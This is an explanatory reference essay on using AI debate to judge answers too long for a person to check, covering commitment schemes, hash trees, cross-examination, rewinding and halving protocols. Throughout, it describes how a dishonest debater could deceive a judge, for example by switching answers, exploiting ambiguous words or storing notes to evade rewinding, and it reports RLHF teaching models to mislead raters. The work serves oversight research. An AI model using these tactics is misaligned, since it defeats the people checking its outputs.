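# Using AI debate to judge answers too long for a person to check

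## The problem of long answers and the debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for training AI systems on tasks that a person cannot judge unaided. Two systems argue in front of a judge, and the judge's decision about which one won is the training signal for both. For example, an AI system might answer a question with a hundred pages, and the judge would have to reach a verdict after reading only a little of the answer.

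### When nobody can check the answer

The usual way to train a model on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The raters' judgment is the only check on whether an output is true, so when they cannot tell a good output from a bad one, training rewards whatever looks good to them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) starts from the concern that people may no longer be able to judge AI systems' actions efficiently once those systems match or exceed people on a wide range of tasks. Approving a bad answer is also a worse error than rejecting a good one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026)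 points out that rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while approving a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

An answer too long for a person to read can still be checked if a program can verify it. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of code, far too much for any person to read, and a proof-checking program confirmed it within a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. No such program exists for a policy report. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a quantitative social science project. The work involves many decisions with several plausible options each, and also unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and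 then analysing the most surprising one. A paper could break that rule even if every sentence in it were true.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well specialists check AI-written research reports. PhD-level researchers proposed questions in fields where they had published, and AI systems wrote reports to answer them. Each researcher picked the three reports they felt most confident about verifying, then labelled a sample of 40 claims per report. A quarter of all the items were planted claims with known answers, and full pay depended on passing this hidden test. The specialists got 60.8% of the planted claims right. Four in five of those claims were false, so marking every claim false would have scored about 80%, and the specialists must have accepted at least roughly a quarter of the false ones. A pilot study had already found the work hard because one report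 can hold hundreds of checkable statements, a single difficult statement can take hours to check, and attention fades along the way. Adding a second annotator helped less than one would expect, because people slightly outside their own field tended to defer to the first annotator.

The same specialists were much more accurate when they judged disagreements between the existing label and an AI system's verdict, with the evidence for each in front of them. Their accuracy rose over four rounds to 90.9%. This is encouraging for debate but not yet evidence for it, because the AI systems got stronger from round to round, the specialists were seeing the same claims again, and nobody had trained the systems to persuade them.

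Researchers disagree about how far training on fallible ratings teaches a model to mislead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people's error rate in judging answers to reading-comprehension questions rose after RLHF, from 42.9% to 58.5% with a reward model built for the task and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and suspect that bugs account for much of the effect. The reward model never saw the story behind the questions, and the model in training saw so little of it that, in 86 to 88% of cases, it could not have worked out the answer. They reran only one setting, using the whole story and a newer model. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the model stopped gaming its grader. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that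 optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

For long answers, the diagnosis probably matters more than the disputed numbers. A grader that cannot see the relevant text ends up rewarding plausibility. This is a fixable bug in a reading-comprehension task, but it is the normal situation when a rater has an hour to check a hundred-page report.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version of their game in five steps:

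1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The judge may be a person or a model trained to imitate one, since human time is expensive. Nobody assigns the debaters a side, so neither has to defend something false. The *answerer* is the debater whose answer is under dispute, and the *challenger* is the one attacking it. Each debater has its own answer to defend, so they take turns in the two roles.

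The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call the central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, a liar loses to a competent opponent, and training a system to win amounts to training it to be honest. They also hope that at every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only their own), both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that practical training methods can get close to such an equilibrium. Finally, they hope that debaters trained this way end up about as capable as systems trained without safety measures, since otherwise developers would have a reason to skip the method.

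The rules of the game don't guarantee any of this, and Irving and colleagues treat the central claim as an empirical matter that could come out differently in different settings. Their most obvious worry is that if a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the opponent may have no argument that changes the judge's mind. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for AI systems learning to exploit such biases. The finding in its title is encouraging for the use of human judges, but less so for any plan to replace them with weaker models.

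### Why one line of argument can be enough

A debate can stay short even when the considerations that bear on a question are endless, because the debaters don't have to list them all. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

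The possible debates on a question form a tree. The question is the root, each possible statement is a branch, and every reply to it branches again. If there were ten sensible choices for each statement, a debate of six statements would be one path out of a million. The judge sees only that path, even though the correct answer depends on the whole tree.

That path is still good evidence because of how the debaters chose it. At every turn, the debater picked the reply most likely to win, so if Alice's strongest line of argument fails, her other lines would have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether an opening move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show the best countermove, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has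 to count the score. The evidence is only as good as the players. A game between two beginners is poor evidence about an opening move, just as a debate is poor evidence about the answer if the challenger overlooked the decisive objection.

There is a mathematical version. Replace the judge by a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Used alone, $H$ can settle only the questions it can compute directly. If one debater may supply a supporting statement $x$, the judge can settle every question of the form "is there an $x$ with $H(q,x)=1$?", which is the class NP: problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone has found them. With an opponent who may reply with any $y$, the question becomes

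$$\exists x\, \forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, whether the first debater has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another quantifier. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues' theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play gives the right answer.

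They present this as an analogy and don't expect real systems to get that far. The theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the step from the theorem to human supervision of such problems as tempting, and argues that the theory should centre on learning instead. The theorem also doesn't directly cover long answers. PSPACE is a class of yes-or-no problems, so the answer in the theorem is a single bit, however large the tree of arguments behind it. One could make a long report part of the question and ask whether it is sound, but a polynomial-time judge has time to read its entire input, even if it runs to a hundred pages, while a person's limits are much tighter.

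### Answers that are too big

In the basic game, an answer is about a sentence long. Irving and colleagues list several ways in which this game is oversimplified, one of which is that answers may be too big. Their example is the request "Give a 100 page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing." They propose that the debaters still choose their answers at the start, and that during the argument they may reveal small parts of either answer to the judge. If one debater is misaligned and has built an answer that would have bad consequences, the other can safely warn the judge without revealing most of that answer.

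The passage includes a proviso that the warning is safe only if the method's safety claims are true. It also relies on a condition from the previous item on the list, that whatever a debater reveals must be authentic. Two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge can't see the coin. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds a reason to take the proviso seriously. A protocol can lead the judge to the right verdict on a claim and still be unsafe as an interaction, because a debater can influence how the judge interprets even truthful evidence by how they frame it. A safe warning needs both the right verdict and a safe interaction.

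Irving and colleagues did not test any of this. In their one machine-learning experiment, debaters revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit. The experiment used a question too large to show the judge, and they left large answers to future work.

That experiment is easy to mistake for a test of long answers, because three different things can be too long in a debate, including the question and the answer. When the question is too long to show, as with a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky or the whole internet, the debaters can pick misleading parts of the hidden material, but they did not make it. When the answer is too long to show, one of the debaters wrote the hidden material and could have shaped it for the debate, for instance by putting a falsehood where an objection would be hard to explain. Somebody will also use the answer afterwards, so a verdict based on a few paragraphs has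 to hold for the rest of it.

The *argument* can be too long to follow even when the question and answer are both short. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of a hundred statements whose judge can only keep three consecutive ones in mind. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of their paper, addresses this case of reasoning too large to show to humans by proposing to narrow the dispute until a single simple claim is left. Narrowing also helps with a long answer, but only once the challenger has found something in it to dispute.

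### A running example

The rest of this reference follows one invented case based on the quantitative-easing request. Nobody has run it as an experiment. The answerer has written a 100-page report of about 40,000 words, with 2,048 checkable statements, or about twenty per page. All but one are true. The false one, on page 64, greatly overstates how fast central banks have sold their bonds back to the market without disruption. A central bank that relied on it would sell too fast and could set off a financial crisis.

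A person could read the report in an afternoon, but checking it at one hour per statement would take 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work. Training would require verdicts on a great many such reports. A spot check of 40 random statements, the number that Huang and colleagues drew from each report, would include the false one about 2% of the time, and even then the judge would have to recognise it as false.

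## Fixing the answer before the debate begins

Suppose the challenger finds the false statement on page 64 and objects to it. If the answerer can still edit its report, it can replace the statement with a true one before the judge looks at the page, and the objection fails. The edit leaves the advice to sell quickly without support, but pointing that out is a different objection, and if the challenger raises that one instead, the answerer can leave the false statement in place. Because the judge follows a single line of argument, it sees only one version of the report, and the answerer can choose the version that defeats whichever objection the challenger raises.

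A reader described the same trick in a comment on *Writeup* by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, which covers debate research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. In a guessing game, one player thinks of a word and the other asks questions to narrow it down. The first player can cheat by switching words whenever the guesser gets close, as long as the new word fits every answer so far. Because the answers never contradict one another, the guesser can't use them to prove that the word changed.

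Formally, the difference is in the order of two quantifiers. Write $W(\ell,c)=1$ if the lie $\ell$ survives the challenge $c$. A liar who must fix the answer first can be sure of winning only if

$$\exists \ell\, \forall c\;\; W(\ell,c)=1,$$

that is, if a single lie survives every challenge. A liar who can wait needs only some lie for each challenge, $\forall c\, \exists \ell\; W(\ell,c)=1$, which is much easier to satisfy. With two possible lies, each of which survives just one of two possible challenges, a committed liar loses to a competent challenger and an uncommitted liar always wins.

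Many of the ways a judge can catch a lying debater require the debater's earlier statements to stay fixed. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an exchange ends when a debater makes a claim that contradicts its answer, contradicts its own earlier arguments, or is specific enough for the judge to verify. If the debater can change its answer and earlier arguments, only the third condition still works against it.

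Fixing the answer also lets the judge learn a lot from a single check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses a game where one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other names a step it believes is wrong, and the judge checks that step against the earlier steps it depends on. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, so a competent opponent can always name one. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the transcript is. But if the first debater could repair the named step and move the error elsewhere, the judge would learn almost nothing from the check.

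### The handwritten-digit experiment

Irving and colleagues measured the value of commitment in a 2018 experiment with MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Only the debaters saw the image. They took turns showing the judge one pixel of the written stroke until the judge had four or six. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose which ones to show. One debater always argued for the true digit and the other always argued for a false one.

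The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels and 48.2% when shown four. Each debater was an untrained tree search, a program that chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game, here 10,000 per move, and using the judge to determine how they would end.

With commitment, both debaters named their digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the judge chose only between those two digits. Without commitment, the judge chose from all ten digits and the liar won on any wrong guess, which amounts to letting the liar name a digit after the last pixel. To find the best committed lie, the researchers ran a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

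| Pixels | Who reveals first | Honest debater wins, no commitment | Honest debater wins, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to an answer before the debate cut its share of wins from 40.3% to 14.8% with four pixels, and from 25.6% to 11.1% with six. It also cut the liar's advantage from going second in the four-pixel game from 17 percentage points to about three. Without commitment, debate hardly helped in the worst case. When the liar went second with four pixels, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time, compared with the judge's 48.2% accuracy on random pixels.

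Irving and colleagues averaged three runs for each lie, because the search is noisy and a liar who gets the best result from nine games benefits from the noise. This averaging slightly favours the committed side. Without it, the honest debater still won 87.7% of the time with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

Even when answers were fixed in advance, some lies still succeeded, mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, for example. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only pixels of the stroke. The natural way to show that a digit is not an 8 is to point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, which debaters could not do under this rule. Debaters who can only quote from a report are likely to have similar trouble showing that it leaves something out.

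The experiment is only indirect evidence about long answers, because it hid the question from the judge, not the answer. It measured how much a liar loses by having to stick to one claim, but not whether a judge can hold a debater to a hundred-page answer after reading three paragraphs of it. The freedom to adapt probably helps a liar even more when the answer is long, since a report can be wrong in far more ways than the nine possible for a digit. The experiment also provides little evidence about people, because the judge was a neural network that the debaters could consult as often as they liked, and the debates used no language.

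### A stored file

In the experiment, a few lines of code kept the liar from changing its digit. Long reports need a more deliberate method. The simplest is for whoever runs the debate to save both reports at the start and have debaters quote them only through a program that copies text from the saved files. Barnes and colleagues used a small version of this, in which a debater could number a piece of text and refer to it later by that number, and the judge could trust that the number brought back the exact words. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar method in the early debate experiments on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, where the judge saw only short verified quotes from the text.

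Saving the answer to a file before the debate requires almost no resources, but the judge has to trust the storage, the display program and everyone who can write to either. For a company training its own models, that is probably good enough, provided the debaters can't access the files. It is less satisfactory when the judge works for somebody else. An outside auditor who receives a paragraph from the developer's server has only the developer's word that it hasn't changed since it was saved.

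Whichever method is used, the timing of the commitment matters as much as its storage. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a company that sees the audit data before committing to a model can get the model certified as over 99% accurate even though it scores below 30% on new data. So in a debate, the answerer has to commit to its answer before it sees any objection, and each debater has to commit to its report before it sees the other's.

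### A hash tree

An auditor who doesn't trust the developer's storage can use cryptography instead. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, for example one of 256 bits. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find two different texts that give the same one. A single hash of the whole report would be enough to fix it, but the judge would then need the whole report to check a quotation. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree after Ralph Merkle, who described it in his 1979 thesis, gets around this. For the running example it works as follows:

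1. The answerer's computer hashes each of the 2,048 statements separately.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 1,024 hashes. It repeats this to get 512, then 256, and after eleven rounds a single hash is left, the root.
3. The answerer gives the judge the root before the debate. This is the commitment.
4. When the challenger wants to show the judge statement 1,300, on page 64, it supplies the statement and eleven further hashes: the hash of the neighbouring statement, and then the neighbour of each hash on the way up.
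5. The judge's computer hashes the statement, joins the result to the first of the eleven, hashes the pair, and carries on to the top. If it arrives at the root, the statement is authentic.

Changing one word of the statement changes its hash and every hash above it, so the calculation no longer produces the original root. To hide the change, the answerer would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The eleven hashes are little work for a computer and take up 352 bytes, about as much as three sentences of text. A report twice as long would need only one more. Christ, Korten and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM*, proved that no scheme built only on a hash function can do substantially better, because the number of hashes the checker computes has to grow with the logarithm of the length. Git, Bitcoin and web browsers already rely on the technique.

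The challenger needs the whole text to look for flaws, so it can recompute the root before the debate starts and complain if it doesn't match. It can also prove any statement authentic without the answerer's help, so the answerer gains nothing by refusing to cooperate. If the rest of the report has to stay hidden, the proof has a small leak. Somebody who guesses the neighbouring statement can check the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the first of the eleven hashes. Adding a secret random string to each statement before hashing prevents this.

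Businesses already settle some disputes this way. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a procedure that uses a hash tree to fix the full state of the machine when two parties disagree about the result of a computation. *Verde* (2025) applies the idea to machine learning. When two parties report different results for the same training run, a referee can ask both for proof that a disputed input was in an earlier saved state, and only the honest one can supply it. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one protocol from this family is in commercial use to make competing agents truthful. These precedents are encouraging for the commitment step but less informative about debate as a whole, because their disputes end in a calculation that the referee can check mechanically, while a dispute about central banks ends in a human judgment.

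With a hash tree, the judge relies on an unproven mathematical assumption instead of a storage provider, and AI systems have recently cast doubt on assumptions of this kind. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. It also cites a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that works only if those results hold. Neither is an attack on a particular hash function. Still, it would be undesirable for the safety of a method for supervising very capable AI systems to depend on those systems being unable to break its cryptography.

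### Questioning an earlier copy

Developers can hold an AI debater to its answer without storing any text, because they can copy the system. Barnes and colleagues call this cross-examination. A debater asks a question about something its opponent wrote earlier, and a copy of the opponent, restored from just after it wrote those words, replies. The question and the reply are each limited to 200 characters. The copy has no access to later objections, so it can't fit its reply to them. The questioner may ask a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which reply to show. Because the questioning happens outside the main debate, it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it.

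This is easy to arrange with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can query the same model again after removing the earlier messages of the debate from its context, so they don't have to run several copies.

In theory, adding cross-examination greatly extends the reach of debate, from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The judge couldn't read a solution of that length, and nobody ever writes it down. Roughly, the argument supposes that at the start of the debate the answerer already has a definite value for every part of the solution, in the sense that copies from that moment usually give the same reply when asked about that part. The challenger can then treat those replies as a written text and look for the mistake in it. If the answerer later departs from them, the challenger can question the early copies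 until it has a contradiction to show the judge. The argument also assumes that the challenger can predict the answerer's replies, which is plausible if both are the same model.

People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes for copying in their experiments with human debaters. In one, each side has two members, one of whom leaves the room. If a debater suspects that an opponent has adjusted a reply to suit the situation, the opponent's absent partner comes back, reads the debate only up to the point in question, and also replies. The challenger's partner then sees both replies and guesses which came from the person who had been outside. A correct guess wins the debate. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always demand the test.

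Barnes and colleagues' deeper worry was that training with cross-examination could be unstable. A liar needs to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies. When all the players are copies of one another, whatever lets a liar's copies agree also lets the opponent predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where both members of a team must make the same move or lose. They think this game has no equilibrium, which is why training could be unstable. If they are right, Irving and colleagues' hope that honesty wins at every equilibrium would not apply, because there would be no equilibrium.

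### Rewinding the model

Guan and colleagues develop a related idea that doesn't need an opponent. In their *rewindable interactive proofs*, a verifier (the judge, or a program acting for the judge) questions a single AI system and can return it to any earlier saved state. If the verifier asked one question after another without rewinding, the system could use the first question to choose its second reply. To prevent this, the verifier saves the system's state when the system is supposed to have settled on its answer, and restores that state before every question.

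Rewinding has the same effect as a written commitment. The saved state includes the source of any random choices, so the system's reply from that state depends only on the question. Its replies to all possible questions therefore amount to a fixed text, even if no one writes them down. Guan and colleagues prove that a cheating system does no better under this procedure than one that had to hand over a complete text first. Rewinding can also be faster than hashing. When they replaced the hash trees in Flock, an existing proof system, with rewinding, the program that produces the proof ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, partly because it could also work at a lower security setting.

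To do without an opponent, the full method needs a further condition, that the result would survive a few wrong judgments. More exactly, if the computation relies on many small judgments, changing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them must not change the outcome. A false outcome then requires more than that fraction of the judgments to be wrong, and random checks will find one. The chance that $t$ checks all miss is at most

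$$(1-\varepsilon)^t.$$

In their experiment, Guan and colleagues used the same kind of six-pixel digit judge as the 2018 debates. The computation showed the judge many random views of one image and took a majority vote on whether the image was a given digit. The fraction $\varepsilon$ was about 0.31, and they wanted the checks to fail with probability below $2^{-41}$, or about one in two trillion, which takes about 76 checks. The formula doesn't include the number of views, so the verifier made a median of about 76 queries to the judge whether the computation used 256 views or $2^{26}$ (about 67 million).

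The test that produced this striking ratio was easy. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that, for a plain majority vote, the verifier could have skipped the proof and sampled about 76 views directly. They also picked images for which the vote was not close. In the largest cases, producing the proof took about 60 times as much work as computing the result. They counted saving and restoring the system as taking no work, which won't be true for a large model.

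The report on quantitative easing doesn't meet the condition. One false statement out of 2,048 is enough to make it dangerous, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be smaller than 1/2,048, and the verifier would have to check everything. This is an objection to removing the challenger, not to rewinding. A debate can use rewinding to fix the answer and still rely on a challenger to find the false statement.

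The more practical danger is memory outside the model. Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if a cheating system has storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can save notes to a file or send messages to another system could record each question, read the record after the rewind, and adapt its replies. Cross-examination has the same weakness. Only someone who controls the machine can rule out such storage, so rewinding suits a developer checking its own models, while an outside auditor is better off with a hash tree.

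### Fixed words, shifting meanings

Barnes and colleagues made debaters commit to specific claims in advance, but found that dishonest debaters could often still reinterpret a claim, without changing its wording, to suit the argument they were making.

Suppose the sentence on page 64 reads that central banks have "shed" bonds at a certain pace without disruption. A central bank can shed bonds by selling them, or by letting them mature without buying new ones. If "shed" covers both, the sentence may well be true, but it doesn't support the advice to *sell* at that pace. If "shed" means only sales, the sentence supports the advice but is false. When the challenger attacks the sentence, the answerer says that "shed" included bonds that matured. When the challenger attacks the step from the sentence to the advice, the answerer says that "shed" meant only sales. Each defence works in the debate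 where it comes up, and a hash tree wouldn't catch the change in meaning because the sentence's wording is the same in both.

In general, the liar asserts $X$, asserts that $X$ implies $Y$, and concludes $Y$. On one reading $X$ is true but doesn't imply $Y$, and on another it implies $Y$ but is false. Barnes and colleagues saw this in debates about physics puzzles. One debater argued that when trapped air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air or the ice alone, and the debater used whichever meaning was convenient.

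The judge can't simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because arguments in these debates were limited to 250 characters, and honest debaters couldn't be precise in that space either. A clarifying question in the open debate would resolve a word with two meanings. But when an argument relies on many unfamiliar concepts, clarifying them all takes more text than the judge can read, and the liar can use whatever remains unclear.

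Cross-examination lets the challenger clarify an ambiguous claim without taking up the judge's time. Before raising any objection, the challenger asks a copy of the answerer, as it was when it finished the report, whether "shed" on page 64 includes bonds that matured. If the copy says yes, the challenger attacks the inference from that sentence to the report's advice; if it says no, the challenger attacks the sentence itself. If copies disagree, the challenger shows the judge the contradiction. A dishonest answerer therefore has to either supply the detail that exposes the flaw or be inconsistent in front of the judge.

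Barnes and colleagues give a small example with a definite right answer. A debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and argues that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two are 5 and 7, but the debater has already counted 5 in the lower part of the range. If it doesn't include 5, only 7 is left. The debater has to choose a definition before knowing which part the opponent will attack, and loses under either definition.

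For a long report, the developer should therefore save the model's state along with the text. The text is a fixed record of what the answerer wrote, and the challenger can use the saved state to ask the answerer what it meant.

Barnes and colleagues were hopeful but not certain that this remedy would work. They could imagine a debater so evasive that it never says anything that could be used against it. When asked about a claim, for example, it might reply that the claim is badly framed and neither true nor false. They answer that a debater who won't stand by a claim shouldn't be able to use it to support its argument, since the opponent can show the judge the evasive reply. That seems right for a claim the whole argument depends on, but the judge has to recognise the evasion, and some questions really are badly framed.

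The rules also let a dishonest challenger mislead the judge, because the challenger may ask a question ten times and show the judge only one reply. If an honest answerer gives a careless reply 5% of the time, the chance of at least one careless reply in ten is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, and the challenger can present that reply as the answerer's position. Showing the judge all ten replies, or a count of them, would mostly remove the problem and add little reading time.

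Cross-examination also doesn't stop a debater from framing accurate statements to suit itself. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyzes a case where a debater slants each report too slightly to lose the debate. The amount of information the debater conveys this way about an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

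## Challenging a passage and showing it to the judge

Once both debaters have committed to their reports, the challenger has to direct the judge to one false statement in, say, a hundred pages. The judge has no reason to trust the challenger about where the error is, and the answerer will dispute whatever it can. Researchers have developed several ways to narrow the dispute, which differ mainly in how much the answerer has to write down beforehand.

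### Halving

Irving and colleagues explain halving with a counting problem. A computer can quickly test whether one number is prime, but nobody can test every number up to $2^{100}$, because there are about $10^{30}$ of them. Suppose Alice states how many are prime. She must also state how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes how many lie in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

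A small example shows why a lie can always be caught. Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, but there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. She puts four of them between 1 and 8 and three between 9 and 16. Bob disputes the upper half, which contains only 11 and 13.
2. She puts one of the three between 9 and 12 and two between 13 and 16. Bob disputes the upper half again.
3. She puts one at 13 or 14 and one at 15 or 16. Bob disputes the second.
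4. She has to choose, and picks 15. The judge divides it by 3.

Bob can find the extra prime wherever Alice hides it. The judge does some addition and one division, and never learns the true total. Getting down to a single number takes four halvings for a list of sixteen and a hundred for a list of $2^{100}$. Bob needs to know the right count for every range, and the argument assumes that he does.

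Irving and colleagues point out that a long chain of reasoning can be debated in the same way as a count if its author states what the first half concludes and the opponent chooses which half to discuss.

Eleven halvings are enough for the report on quantitative easing, because $2^{11}=2{,}048$. After six, the dispute covers 32 statements, or about a page and a half, and after eleven only the false one is left. Claims about each half are harder to make for a report than for a count of primes, where the answerer gives two numbers that must add up to the previous one. For a report, the answerer has to state what each half establishes, for example that the first fifty pages show that bond purchases lowered long-term interest rates, and the last fifty that central banks can reverse them quickly without harm. The challenger accepts the first claim and disputes the second, and the answerer then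 splits the second half again.

Two such summaries can't be combined mechanically, so the judge has to decide whether they jointly support the claim they came from. The challenger must therefore also be able, in every round, to accept both halves and dispute the step that joins them. Also, if a conclusion on page 20 of a report depends on a figure on page 64, no split by page number separates what the answerer has shown from what it hasn't.

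If the answerer claims only that every statement in each half is true, halving is unnecessary, because the challenger can name the false statement directly. Identifying one of 2,048 statements takes eleven binary digits, one for each left-or-right choice, so naming the statement conveys exactly as much information as eleven halvings. Halving is more useful when the answerer hasn't written out its full reasoning, since the answerer then has to supply only the part that the challenger disputes.

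*The limits of AI safety via debate* points out that this method assumes a claim breaks down into parts that the judge can check in a reasonable time. Its example is a debater who has to explain a modern computer game to a person from 1800, apparently starting with electricity. According to a later correction to the essay, the person wouldn't need to understand electricity fully to verify the claim. That seems right, and it makes the assumption weaker than it first appears, but some part of the argument still has to end in something the judge can check.

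Some flaws also can't be traced to a single step. Irving and colleagues describe a simulation with random noise, in which a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step is plausible but the outcome is almost impossible. Halving doesn't find the flaw, because no individual step is wrong. The opponent could show a second plausible run with a different outcome, but a dishonest debater could do the same against an honest simulation. Irving and colleagues leave the problem open.

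A report could mislead in much the same way by choosing the more optimistic of two defensible estimates at fifty different points. All its statements would be true, but its advice would still be bad. The challenger's best reply is probably to make a claim about the pattern, such as that 45 of the 50 estimates come from the optimistic end of the published range. Because this claim is a count, the answerer can dispute it by halving. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar method for weighing many pieces of evidence, in which one debater states a summary and the other may challenge any aspect of it. They expect this to work perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation like addition, but don't know whether it works in general.

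### Pointing at the first flaw

When the answerer has already written everything down, the challenger can go straight to the mistake. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the earliest error is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that this lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6. They continue until they disagree about a single inference simple enough for the judge to check.

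By calling the lemma the *first* mistake, Alice accepts everything before it. The judge can take the earlier lemmas as given and only has to check whether this one follows from them. The rule also stops Alice from rejecting one statement after another if Bob defends the lemma successfully, because she has already said where the first flaw is.

The final inference may still contain words that mean nothing to the judge. In Irving and colleagues' example, the debaters Alice and Bob agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see that its uniqueness follows from those three statements, and rules for Bob. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy. They don't know whether people are good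 at checking logic in words they don't understand, or whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

The first-flaw rule needs some adjustment for reports. In a proof, each lemma depends only on earlier ones, so page order matches the order of support. But a report often opens with its conclusions. If the summary on page 1 recommends selling bonds quickly, a challenger who must name the first flaw in page order would have to attack the summary, and the debate would begin with the broadest claim in the document. It makes more sense to require the challenger to name a false statement whose own supports are all true. The challenger would then name the statement on page 64 rather than the recommendation on page 1, which relies on it.

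Finding the first flaw is now a standard test for language models. *FaithSieve* (2026) defines it as the earliest step that makes a proof mathematically unreliable, and uses two scores, one for telling valid proofs from invalid ones and one for also naming the right step. A challenger needs the second skill, which is harder. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a report. It used language models to insert errors that invalidated a key claim into peer-reviewed papers, then measured how well five models could locate the errors in 713 cases. The best of the five, GPT 5, had the right passage among its ten guesses 39.1% of the time. Current models are much stronger, so this probably understates what a challenger could do now, although the first-flaw rule allows only one guess.

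### Arguing about one objection

Most arguments outside mathematics don't contain numbers to add or numbered lemmas. Barnes and colleagues began with free-form debates between people about physics puzzles, and found that it was hard to get dishonest debaters to answer directly. In one debate about whether melting ice changes the water level, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density varied within the iceberg. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and then asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and in many debates each side ended up repeating the best part of its case.

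Their later rules force the debaters to argue about one thing at a time:

1. Each debater supports its position with two to four claims. The position and the claims together may take up 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, with another 250 characters for all of them.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
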